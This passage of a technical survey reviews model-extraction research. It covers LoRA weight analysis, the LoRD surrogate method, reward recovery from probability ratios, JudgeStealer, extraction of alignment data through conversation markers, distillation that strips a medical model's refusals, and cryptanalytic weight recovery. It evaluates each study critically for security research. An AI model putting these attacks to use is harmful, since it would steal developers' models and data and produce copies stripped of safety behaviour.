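Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives the update exactly, up to the precision of the stored weights, but only if the attacker uses the right base. If the attacker subtracts a different release of the same model, the result also includes the differences between the two releases. A layer that the developer added for the task has no counterpart in the base, so all of it belongs to the update.

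Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights isolates the fine-tuned part more cleanly than any query attack does. The resulting update does nothing useful without the base, so subtraction separates the weights but not the abilities. It is mainly useful for learning how the developer made the model.

### What the update reveals about the training data

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, estimated from LoRA weights how many images a developer had used to fine-tune an image generator. An attacker trying to reconstruct private training images could use this number to know when to stop looking. A photo agency that charges by the image could use it to check a customer's bill.

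The method works because a model overfits faster to a small set of images, which pushes its weights further from the base. Salama and colleagues measured the size of the change in each layer by adding up the squares of its entries:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} \left(\Delta W_{ij}\right)^2$$

This number tended to be larger for models trained on fewer images. The singular values of $\Delta W$, which measure how strong the change is in each of its main directions, were more informative than the total.

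The attacker first fine-tunes reference models on datasets of known sizes. For each layer of the unknown model, the attacker finds the reference layer with the most similar singular values and records the size of the dataset used to train it. The attacker then predicts the size that was recorded most often. In the main tests, Salama and colleagues used up to 90 reference models and tried the method on Stable Diffusion models trained on other sets of images.

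| Possible dataset sizes | Correct predictions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 41.77 images |

The average errors look small partly because the method chose from only five or six sizes, and the true size was always one of them. Still, random guessing would be right only 17 to 20 percent of the time, and always answering "3" in the first test would give an average error of 1.5 images, about four times the method's error.

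The attacker also needs to know roughly how the developer trained the model. Accuracy in the middle test fell from 86.1 to 81.5 percent when the batch size changed, and to 59.7 percent when the developer added mirror images to the training data. Salama and colleagues tested only image generators, so their results don't show whether the method would work on a language model.

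## Attacks on what alignment training added

A skill added by fine-tuning usually has right and wrong answers, so an evaluator can score a copy of it. What alignment training adds takes several forms and is harder to score.

An attacker might want the reward function, which scores replies during training, to align their own model. They might settle for the victim model's judgements of quality, such as which of several replies it rates highest. They might also want to copy the victim's behaviour, including what it refuses, or recover the examples its developer trained it on. These attacks require different kinds of access.

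### How LoRD trains a surrogate

Most query attacks train the surrogate to assign higher probability to the victim's exact replies. Liang, Ye and colleagues argue in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that this method suits an aligned victim poorly, because the victim was trained by comparing better replies with worse ones. Their attack, LoRD, also trains the surrogate on such comparisons, but without the owner's preference data or reward model.

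The attacker sends each prompt $x$ to the victim once and stores the text of the reply, $y_{\text{vic}}$. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The surrogate from the previous round, with weights $\theta_{t-1}$, writes two candidate replies of its own.
2. The attacker calculates how much the probability of each candidate $y$ has changed under the current weights, $\theta_t$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log P_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\theta_{t-1}}(y \mid x)$$

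3. The candidate with the larger increase becomes the preferred reply, $y^+$, and the other becomes the rejected reply, $y^-$.
4. If the preferred candidate misses fixed thresholds, the attacker replaces it with the victim's reply. This helps early on, when the surrogate's own replies are poor.
5. The attacker updates the surrogate's weights using the two candidates and the victim's reply.

The third step relies on the idea that training has been making the surrogate's replies more like the victim's, so a candidate that has become more likely probably resembles the victim's reply. Suppose the prompt asks for a translation, and the victim answered "The minister resigned on Monday." The surrogate writes two candidates, "The minister stepped down on Monday" and "The minister was Monday." The first candidate's probability has risen from 1 to 2 percent, and the second's has fallen from 1 to 0.8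 percent. Their log probabilities have therefore changed by 0.69 and −0.22, so LoRD selects the first as the better reply without asking the victim to compare them.

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[(1-\lambda)\log\frac{P_{\theta_t}(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y^- \mid x)} + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{P_{\theta_t}(y_{\text{vic}} \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

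The first part widens the gap between the surrogate's two candidates. The second part, an anchor, widens the gap between the victim's reply and the rejected candidate. The clip function limits the anchor's size to keep training stable, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues weighted them equally and passed the total through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1.

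### Whether LoRD works for the reasons given

Liang and colleagues claim that LoRD is consistent with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both methods widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected reply, while ordinary imitation only raises the probability of one reply. The claim is fair as a description of the loss functions, but LoRD derives its preferences from changes in the surrogate's own probabilities, whereas alignment gets them from people or from a reward model trained on people's choices. The attacker therefore never observes what the victim's owner preferred.

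The experiments also give reasons to doubt that this similarity explains LoRD's results. Training did not converge without the anchor, the part closest to ordinary imitation. Liang and colleagues also tried a method closer to real preference training, asking the victim which of two surrogate translations was better. With 16 queries, the best version of this method scored 22.8 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, while LoRD scored 27.1. With 256 queries, the preference method's best score fell to 5.0.

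The victim's feedback was part of the problem, since the victim chose the first translation in only 84 of 255 answers even though the order was random. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the surrogate had no good answer to learn from when both of its translations were poor. LoRD avoids this second problem because its anchor supplies the victim's own answer.

They argue that, ideally, LoRD and ordinary imitation reach the same result with enough data, so LoRD's main advantage would be that it needs fewer queries. Their theoretical argument compares the number of queries needed to cover all possible text. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, prompts of $N_Q$ tokens and replies of $N_R$ tokens, they put it at

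$$O\!\left(V^{N_Q} \cdot V^{N_R}\right) \text{ for ordinary imitation}, \qquad O\!\left(V^{N_Q} \cdot C\right) \text{ for LoRD}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the surrogate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and ten-token prompts, $V^{N_Q}$ is already about $10^{45}$. Neither formula says much about an attack that uses 64 queries.

The experimental evidence is more useful but narrow. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical common sense, LoRD needed 87 percent fewer queries than ordinary imitation before its accuracy levelled off. Liang and colleagues report that reduction only for this dataset. The table gives their results for a surrogate based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the victim.

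| Test | Queries | Before the attack | Ordinary imitation | LoRD | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (accuracy) | 64 | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| TruthfulQA (accuracy) | 64 | 39.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 41.4% |
| Czech to English (BLEU-4) | 16 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| German to English (BLEU-4) | 16 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 37.7 |
| Finnish to English (BLEU-4) | 16 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 25.2 |

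LoRD did better than ordinary imitation in every row, but the differences for Czech and German are smaller than the variation between runs. TruthfulQA can't distinguish the methods because the victim was only 2.3 points better than the untrained surrogate, and LoRD's results had a standard deviation of 5 points. An attacker who also used the victim's token probabilities scored 46.3 percent on that test, higher than both LoRD and the victim.

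The translation scores more than doubled after 16 examples, which are far too few to teach a model Czech. The surrogate probably already knew the language from pretraining and learned from the victim how to present its answer. These results therefore provide little evidence about alignment, even though the attack uses a training method from alignment.

Liang and colleagues' "fidelity" can also mislead, because they divide the surrogate's task score by the victim's without comparing the two models' answers. On PIQA, LoRD's surrogate would have 95 percent fidelity by this definition, and the untrained surrogate 75 percent.

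Liang and colleagues included two datasets that test behaviour alignment is meant to shape. They trained surrogates on the victim's replies to prompts from these datasets, then used Perspective API, an automatic service, to score the surrogates' replies for toxicity, insults, profanity, severe toxicity and threats. On the SafeRLHF dataset, the toxicity score fell from 7.92 before the attack to 4.87 with ordinary imitation and 3.55 with LoRD. LoRD scored better than ordinary imitation on eight of the ten measures across the two datasets, but on SafeRLHF its profanity and severe toxicity scores were slightly worse than before the attack.

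These results show that the surrogate's language became less toxic, but not that it became more like the victim's, because Liang and colleagues do not report the victim's scores. The five measures mostly capture offensive language. A polite reply with dangerous instructions could score well on all of them, so the test doesn't establish whether the surrogate trained with LoRD learned to refuse the same requests as the victim.

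LoRD may also make copying harder to prove. Liang and colleagues watermarked the replies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by making it favour a secret set of tokens. When $\lambda$ was below 0.8, LoRD's surrogates generally showed weaker traces of the watermark than ordinary surrogates, because they learned more from their own wording and less from the victim's. So a missing watermark is weak evidence that nobody copied the model.

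### Reading a reward from two models' probabilities

An attacker with suitable access could recover reward information more directly, by comparing an aligned model with the version from just before alignment. Developers use that earlier version as a reference during training, so that the model doesn't drift too far while chasing high scores. For each prompt, training looks for the probabilities $P$ that maximise

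$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. As Liang and colleagues derive in their appendix, the ideal solution is

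$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The aligned model starts from the reference model's probabilities, raises those of replies with high rewards and lowers the rest. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The attacker can calculate the ratio from the two models. Calculating $Z(x)$ directly would mean adding up a term for every possible reply, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the attacker compares two replies to the same prompt:

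$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{P^*(y_1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P^*(y_2 \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the reference model gives two short replies a probability of 10 percent each, and the aligned model gives them 20 and 5 percent. The logarithms of the ratios of aligned to reference probability are 0.69 and −0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the first reply's reward is 0.69 higher than the second's. An attacker can't tell from this difference whether either reply is good. The attacker also can't tell whether the first reply has a higher reward than a reply to another prompt, because each prompt has its own unknown $Z(x)$.

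An attacker who doesn't know $\beta$ can recover the order of the replies and the relative sizes of the gaps, but not the scale of the rewards. The formula also assumes that training found the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. The ratio therefore describes the preferences that the finished model expresses, which may differ from the reward model's scores. The best check would be to compare the ratio with those scores on replies that the attacker did not use when setting up the method.

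The main obstacle to reward reconstruction is access. The attacker needs the probability of a complete reply under the model before and after alignment training, which is simple to calculate with the weights of both versions. A customer who sees only text from the aligned version can't calculate it, so the attack remains mostly a concern for model families whose developers publish weights from several training stages.

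### JudgeStealer: asking for the verdicts

An attacker who can't calculate probabilities can ask a model for its judgements instead. Many developers use language models as judges that score replies or choose between them, and a reward model does the same during alignment. *JudgeStealer* describes an attack that copies a judge using only its judgements.

The attack derives comparisons from scores. If a judge gives three replies 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, the attacker can work out all three pairwise preferences and the full ranking. Three requests therefore yield seven labels, which would take seven requests if the attacker asked for each one directly. On average, the derived preferences and rankings agreed with the judge's direct answers about 89 percent of the time.

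The attacker picks questions in batches, favouring those that differ from earlier ones, those for which the surrogate's score is uncertain, and those that expose the surrogate's biases. For instance, the surrogate might give a reply a higher score when the attacker adds an empty opening phrase, or rank two replies differently when the attacker swaps their order.

The surrogate trains on the scores first. Because a 7 is closer to an 8 than to a 2, the training target for each score also gives a little weight to neighbouring scores. The surrogate then trains on the derived comparisons and rankings, and finally on all of this data together to preserve its scoring ability. Without that final step, its exact agreement with GPT-5.4's scores on one dataset fell from 38.3 to 27.3 percent.

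The researchers attacked four general models that they had prompted to act as judges. For each question, they collected replies from three models drawn at random from a pool of 25. The table shows the agreement between a small surrogate, Qwen3-1.7B, and the victim on questions from the GPT4All dataset. In each cell, the first number is for a simple attack that sends random questions in all three formats, and the second is for JudgeStealer.

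| Victim | Same score | Within one point | Same choice between two replies | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.8% / 36.1% | 38.4% / 61.0% | 42.3% / 78.3% | 62.8% / 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% / 45.0% | 57.7% / 67.0% | 77.2% / 81.3% | 64.7% / 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.0% / 35.3% | 57.3% / 64.0% | 79.4% / 85.8% | 70.0% / 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% / 54.0% | 56.0% / 73.3% | 82.9% / 87.0% | 70.0% / 71.7% |

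In the headline result for scoring, the surrogate came within one point of the victim's score on a ten-point scale 73.3 percent of the time. It gave exactly the same score 54.0 percent of the time. The looser measure accepts three of the ten possible scores for most questions, so a surrogate that always answered 8 would often agree with a judge that usually awards 7, 8 or 9. The main results don't include a constant-answer control like this or report how often the surrogate agreed with the victim before the attack, so they don't show how much of the agreement came from the attack.

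The comparison with random questions is better evidence that the method helps. The surrogate matched 20.8 percent of GPT-5.4's scores with the simple attack, 34.9 percent when the researchers chose questions at random but kept the rest of the method, and 36.1 percent with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from reusing the scores and from how the surrogate trained on them, rather than from choosing questions carefully.

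LoRD matched the victim's exact score less often than the simple attack did in 13 of the 16 combinations of victim, dataset and surrogate. The task may be part of the reason, since LoRD was designed for text and a score is a single number. Still, the results show that an attack doesn't necessarily copy judgements well just because its training method is modelled on alignment.

Even the JudgeStealer results are ambiguous evidence about alignment, because a general model's ability to judge replies may come from any training stage and the prompt supplies the criteria. The fifth victim, UniRRM, is a better test because it is a dedicated reward model. On questions from the Alpaca dataset, the surrogate's scores differed from UniRRM's by an average of 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. When choosing between two replies, the surrogate agreed with UniRRM 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.7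 percent for the simple attack. This is direct evidence that an attacker can approximate a reward function by asking for scores.

The experiments don't show how a live service would respond, because the researchers collected the victim models' judgements in advance and replayed them during the attacks. They also report query budgets as a share of the candidate questions, but each question needs three scores, one for each reply.

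### Recovering the examples used for alignment

A developer may publish an aligned model's weights but keep its training examples secret. *Extracting alignment data in open models*, by Barbero, Gu and colleagues, describes an attack that uses conversation markers to recover such examples. The attack relies on developers introducing these markers only after pretraining. If an attacker supplies just the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates both a question and an answer.

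Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish the 939,000 examples used in supervised training. They generated texts with the 13-billion-parameter version and searched for the training example closest to each one. The number they recovered depended heavily on what they counted as a match.

A standard method compares the characters in two texts:

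$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

$\mathrm{Lev}(A,B)$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns text $A$ into text $B$, and $|A|$ is the length of $A$. Researchers often require a similarity of at least 0.9 to count a match. By that standard, almost none of 100,000 generated texts matched a training example.

Barbero and colleagues give an example of what this misses. The model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and working as a training example, but with different wrong options and slightly different surrounding wording. The character similarity was only 0.70. The similarity between the texts' embeddings, which are close together when the meanings are similar, was 0.99, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.95.

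Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what an attacker can extract. String matching gives lower scores to longer texts and to texts with changes that barely affect their value for training. But the estimate depends on the thresholds for string matching and embeddings, and they chose the one for embeddings by looking at examples. It also depends on what the attacker wants. A maths problem with a few changed numbers can teach a model the same method, but a password with a few changed characters is useless, so string matching remains the better test for secrets.

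High similarity can also arise without memorisation, because two ordinary maths problems may have much in common. In a separate test, texts that began with the full opening marker had an average similarity of 0.892 to their closest training example, compared with 0.857 for texts that began with only a general start-of-document marker. The opening marker therefore steers the model towards its post-training data, but a similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that had never trained on these examples would provide a better baseline than the general marker.

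Barbero and colleagues then tested whether the recovered data was useful. They used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the recovered examples, then trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 of them and another copy on the original data.

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
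| MATH (competition problems) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| PopQA (facts) | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 59.5% | 59.2% |

The averages are close, at 50.9 and 49.7 percent, but the model trained on the recovered data scored 16 points lower than the one trained on the original data on following instructions, one of the main things this training is supposed to teach. The results also omit the base model's scores. Much of what MMLU and PopQA measure is learned in pretraining, so similar scores on those tests may have little to do with the recovered examples.

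The retraining result also does not prove memorisation, because training on an aligned model's output is distillation, which can work even if none of the output resembles the original training data. Conversely, Barbero and colleagues point out that ordinary distillation may partly train the surrogate on the victim's own training examples. Comparing surrogates trained on close matches to the original data with surrogates trained on equally good but less similar texts would help separate the effects of memorisation and distillation.

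The attack also worked on reinforcement learning data, which is more surprising because that training rewards the model for good answers, not for reproducing questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained this way on mathematics, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Training raised the probability of some questions from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. In another experiment, Barbero and colleagues used 57,000 recovered problems to retrain a base model with reinforcement learning. On four mathematics tests, it regained most of the performance of a model trained on the original problems.

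These attacks require the attacker to control the markers. Commercial services add them automatically, so a customer can't normally submit an opening marker with nothing after it. The results are therefore strong evidence of a risk to developers who publish weights but withhold their training data, but much weaker evidence of a risk to closed models.

### A surrogate that learned from harmless replies

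Most attackers who want to copy a skill have no reason to ask the victim model harmful questions, so the replies they collect may contain few or no refusals. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested what happens to a surrogate trained on such replies. They sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the replies. The attack cost about $12.

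They then gave the victim, the surrogate and the untrained Llama model 50 harmful medical requests, on subjects such as drug misuse and dangerous home procedures. They measured how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of declining, and how often Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, marked its reply unsafe.

| Model | Answered the request | Reply marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Victim (Meditron-7B) | 14% | 66% |
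| Llama 3 before the attack | 78% | 46% |
| Surrogate | 94% | 86% |

The surrogate did worst on both measures, but the victim's two results are hard to reconcile. The victim answered only 7 of the 50 requests, yet the classifier marked 33 of its replies as unsafe, so at least 26 replies counted as both refusals and unsafe. The classifier may have flagged replies for their subject as well as their advice, or some refusals may have included harmful content. The loss of refusals is the clearer result, since the victim declined 86 percent of the requests and the surrogate only 6 percent.

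A simple agreement score would have hidden the problem. The classifier gave the surrogate and the victim the same verdict on 40 of the 50 requests, compared with 34 for the untrained Llama model, which by itself would suggest that the attack brought the surrogate closer to the victim. But while the surrogate gave unsafe replies to all 33 requests that the victim answered unsafely, it gave safe replies to only 7 of the 17 that the victim answered safely. The untrained model gave safe replies to 14 of those 17.

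Jahan and Sun conclude that medical ability transfers while alignment collapses, but their evidence that ability transfers is weaker. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, was 0.42 between the surrogate's and the victim's replies to harmless questions, lower than the 0.50 between the untrained model's and the victim's. Another measure rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. Neither measures whether the surrogate's medical answers were correct.

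The study also doesn't show that the victim's replies caused the loss. The surrogate failed to acquire the victim's safety behaviour and lost some of its own, but this might have happened with any large set of harmless medical answers. Training the same Llama model on answers written by doctors would test this. The study doesn't show that refusals are impossible to copy either, because the attacker collected none. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker queried the victim with prompts from safety datasets, and most measures of toxic language improved.

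An evaluator therefore has to test skill and alignment separately, before and after the attack. The alignment test should include requests that the victim refuses. It should also include harmless requests that resemble them, to detect a surrogate that refuses too much.

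## Checking recovered parameters and identical function

An attacker may claim to have recovered a victim's weights, or to have built a copy that computes the same function. An evaluator who has both models can test either claim more strictly than a claim about skills or refusals. But they can't just subtract one set of weights from the other, because many sets of weights compute the same function.

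### Why the distance between weights misleads

Suppose a ReLU network has a hidden neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −1, a bias (an added constant) of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the neuron adds this amount to the output:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$$

The attacker's copy has the same neuron, but with the incoming weights and bias multiplied by $c = 4$ and the outgoing weight divided by 4:

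$$0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(8x_1 - 4x_2 + 2)$$

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the two expressions are equal for every input. If both inputs are 1, for example, each gives 4.5. But the distance between the two sets of four numbers is

$$\sqrt{6^2 + (-3)^2 + 1.5^2 + (-2.25)^2} \approx 7.2$$

A useless copy with all four numbers set to zero would be 3.8 away from the victim, so by this measure it is closer than the perfect copy. Any positive $c$ leaves the function unchanged, and a large enough $c$ makes the distance arbitrarily large. A negative $c$ changes the function, because a ReLU passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones.

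The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary too. Swapping two neurons, along with the next layer's weights for them, leaves the output the same. A layer of eight neurons has 40,320 possible orders. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists two more changes that don't affect the output: merging neurons that have identical weights and biases, and removing a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. A copy that computes the same function can therefore have fewer neurons than the victim.

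### Aligning two networks before comparing them

An evaluator with both sets of weights can remove the effects of scale and order as follows:

1. Normalise the scale. Divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by that length. Both versions of the neuron above then have incoming weights of 0.894 and −0.447, a bias of 0.224 and an outgoing weight of 6.71.
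2. Match the neurons. Pair each neuron in the copy's first hidden layer with the most similar neuron in the victim's, and put the next layer's incoming weights in the same order. Then do the same for the next layer.
3. Compare the weights and biases. Report the largest difference as well as the average.
4. Calculate how large an error the remaining differences could cause in the output.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used a similar procedure but matched the neurons before fitting the scale. The matching sometimes failed even when the copy's outputs were within about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ of the victim's on nearly all inputs. They suspect that networks have symmetries besides scale and order. A failed match therefore doesn't prove that the attack failed, although a good match is strong evidence of recovery.

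For the fourth step, let $A$ and $b$ be the weights and biases of one of the victim's layers, and $\tilde{A}$ and $\tilde{b}$ those of the copy. If the victim's layer receives input $x$ and the copy's input differs from it by at most $e_{\text{in}}$, the difference between their outputs is at most

$$e_{\text{out}} \le \|\tilde{A}\|\,e_{\text{in}} + \|\tilde{A} - A\|\,\|x\| + \|\tilde{b} - b\|$$

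For a matrix, $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU cannot increase the difference, so the evaluator can carry the bound from one layer to the next.

Suppose $\|\tilde{A}\| = 2$, the weights differ by 0.001, the biases differ by 0.0005 and the input has a length of at most 10. If the input has no error, the first layer's output error is at most 0.0105. If the second layer has the same weight and bias errors but inputs of length up to 20, its output error is at most 0.0415, about four times as large. Small weight errors can therefore lead to much larger output errors in a deep network.

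The error bound that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov print multiplies the incoming error by $\|\tilde{A} - A\|$ and leaves out the term with $\|x\|$. If the inputs and biases were exact, the bound would be zero however wrong the weights were. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but an evaluator shouldn't use the printed version.

### Stating how close the outputs are

Computers round their calculations, so even an excellent copy rarely gives exactly the victim's output. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore relax functional equivalence with two numbers. A surrogate is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent to its victim on a set of inputs $\mathcal{R}$ if

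$$\Pr_{x \in \mathcal{R}}\left[\,|f_S(x) - f_V(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The error may exceed $\varepsilon$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. If $\delta$ is zero, $\varepsilon$ bounds the worst-case error.

To estimate $\varepsilon$ for $\delta = 10^{-9}$, they ran both models on a billion random inputs and took the largest error. This estimate is slightly optimistic. If one input in a billion had an error above $\varepsilon$, a sample of that size would contain no such inputs 37 percent of the time. With 95 percent confidence, the sample shows only that fewer than about three inputs in a billion have an error above $\varepsilon$.

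Sampling cannot establish the largest possible error, however many inputs are tested. Bounds carried through the layers give an upper limit on it, and for small networks an optimisation program can search for the input that produces it. The program is accurate to $10^{-10}$, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

An error limit also means little unless we know which inputs it covers. A small mistake in a weight usually causes a larger output error as the inputs grow, so a limit that holds for pixel values between 0 and 1 may fail for values in the thousands.

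An evaluator who can only query the victim has to compare the two models on a sample of inputs. Agreement on that sample can't prove functional equivalence, though a single disagreement too large to be rounding error disproves it.

### Recovering networks with few layers

Jagielski and colleagues tested their direct recovery method on networks with one hidden layer. Their handwritten-digit classifiers had 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, and the attacks took about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copies gave the victim's label on all 10,000 test images. For the largest, the copies disagreed with the victim on an average of two images. The recovered first-layer weights had an average precision of 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits.

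That average includes occasional large errors. Roughly one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong, which gave a neuron a wrong weight and then a wrong bias, and the bias affects the neuron's calculation on every input. In the worst example, the copy agreed with the victim on only 80 percent of test images. Jagielski and colleagues raised this to 99.75 percent by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and using training to correct the biases and fit the last layer.

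Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov later calculated the worst-case error of this attack on similar networks and compared it with that of their own attack. They treated extraction as cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, with the weights as the secret key. Like the earlier attack, theirs recovers a neuron's incoming weights, up to an unknown multiplier, from the change in the output's slope at critical points, the inputs where the neuron switches on or off. Once the attacker has recovered a whole layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the next layer in the same way.

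Errors in one layer spread to the next, so the attack also refines each layer before moving on. It finds more critical points for each neuron and solves for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about one part in 30,000 to one in 30 billion.

The table compares the two attacks. The first column gives the number of inputs, neurons in each hidden layer, and outputs.

| Victim | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Largest weight error | Limit on worst-case output error |
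|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 300,000 | 0.31 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 600,000 | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 0.29 | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3 million | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 370,000 | $1 \times 10^{-12}$ | $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |
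| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 230,000 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |

An output error of 23 is very large, because a raw score of 5 in a yes-or-no classifier means a probability above 99 percent. The random samples contained errors of about 9 and 28, so the limits for the older attack weren't just pessimistic. The victim models differed from those in the original experiments, so these figures don't contradict the near-perfect agreement on test images. But they show why agreement on ordinary images is poor evidence of functional equivalence.

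### Signs and deeper networks

The unknown multiplier must have the right sign, because only positive multipliers leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. For the harder layers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tried every combination of signs. The number of combinations grows from about a million for a layer of 20 neurons to about $10^{77}$ for a layer of 256.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoid this search. Starting at a critical point, they push the input slightly in two opposite directions, chosen to affect the target neuron much more than the others. The push reaches the output only on the side where the neuron is active, because the ReLU blocks it on the other side. Other neurons can obscure the difference, so the researchers repeat the test at about 200 points and take the more common answer. The method took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer to find the signs in a network with eight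 hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights.

The experiment assumed the attacker had already recovered the weights apart from their signs, as *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it would be wrong to report it as the extraction of 1.2 million weights. When other researchers tried the earlier method for recovering the weights apart from their signs, they couldn't get past the third hidden layer.

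Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. At some critical points, too few neurons in the previous layer were active to give the attacker enough independent equations. The attack also wrongly assigned some neurons from deeper layers to the layer being recovered. After fixing both, they ran complete attacks on networks with eight hidden layers, using only their inputs and raw outputs. Each query count in the table is the total for recovering weights and signs, and the parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

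| Victim | Parameters | Queries | Useful weights recovered | Inputs covered | Relative output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 8 neurons per layer | About 6,800 | 300 million | 99.68% | 74.8% | At most $3 \times 10^{-5}$ on 75% of inputs |
| Object classifier, 8 neurons per layer | About 25,000 | 930 million | 99.90% | 73.5% | At most $4 \times 10^{-4}$ on 74% of inputs |
| Digit classifier, 16 neurons per layer | About 14,500 | – | Attack stopped at the seventh layer | – | – |

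"Useful" weights are those that can affect the output somewhere in the test region. An input is covered if none of the missing weights can affect its output. In the first digit classifier, 0.32 percent of the weights were missing, which left a quarter of the inputs uncovered.

The overall percentage of weights recovered is high mostly because the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, holds about 93 percent of them. In the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, the attack recovered only 85 to 88 percent. A single missing weight in the seventh layer could affect the output for 11 percent of inputs. Reports of recovered weights should therefore give the figure for each layer and the share of inputs covered.

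Extra queries don't always help, because some weights connect two neurons that are sometimes active together, but never at the critical points the attacker can use. In a test that assumed perfect recovery of the earlier layers, doubling the number of critical points raised the first digit classifier's coverage only from 74.1 to 74.8 percent. Coverage of the 16-neuron network, which had no such weights, rose from 71.4 to 79.5 percent.

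Coverage of real digit images could also be higher or lower than these figures. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues sampled inputs with every coordinate between −1,000 and 1,000, and almost none of those inputs look like digits.

### Recovering weights from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure the slope of the output. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes from, say, "dog" to "car". The boundary is flat until a neuron switches on or off, and then it usually bends. The attacker follows the boundary and records where it bends, which reveals the same kind of information as critical points.

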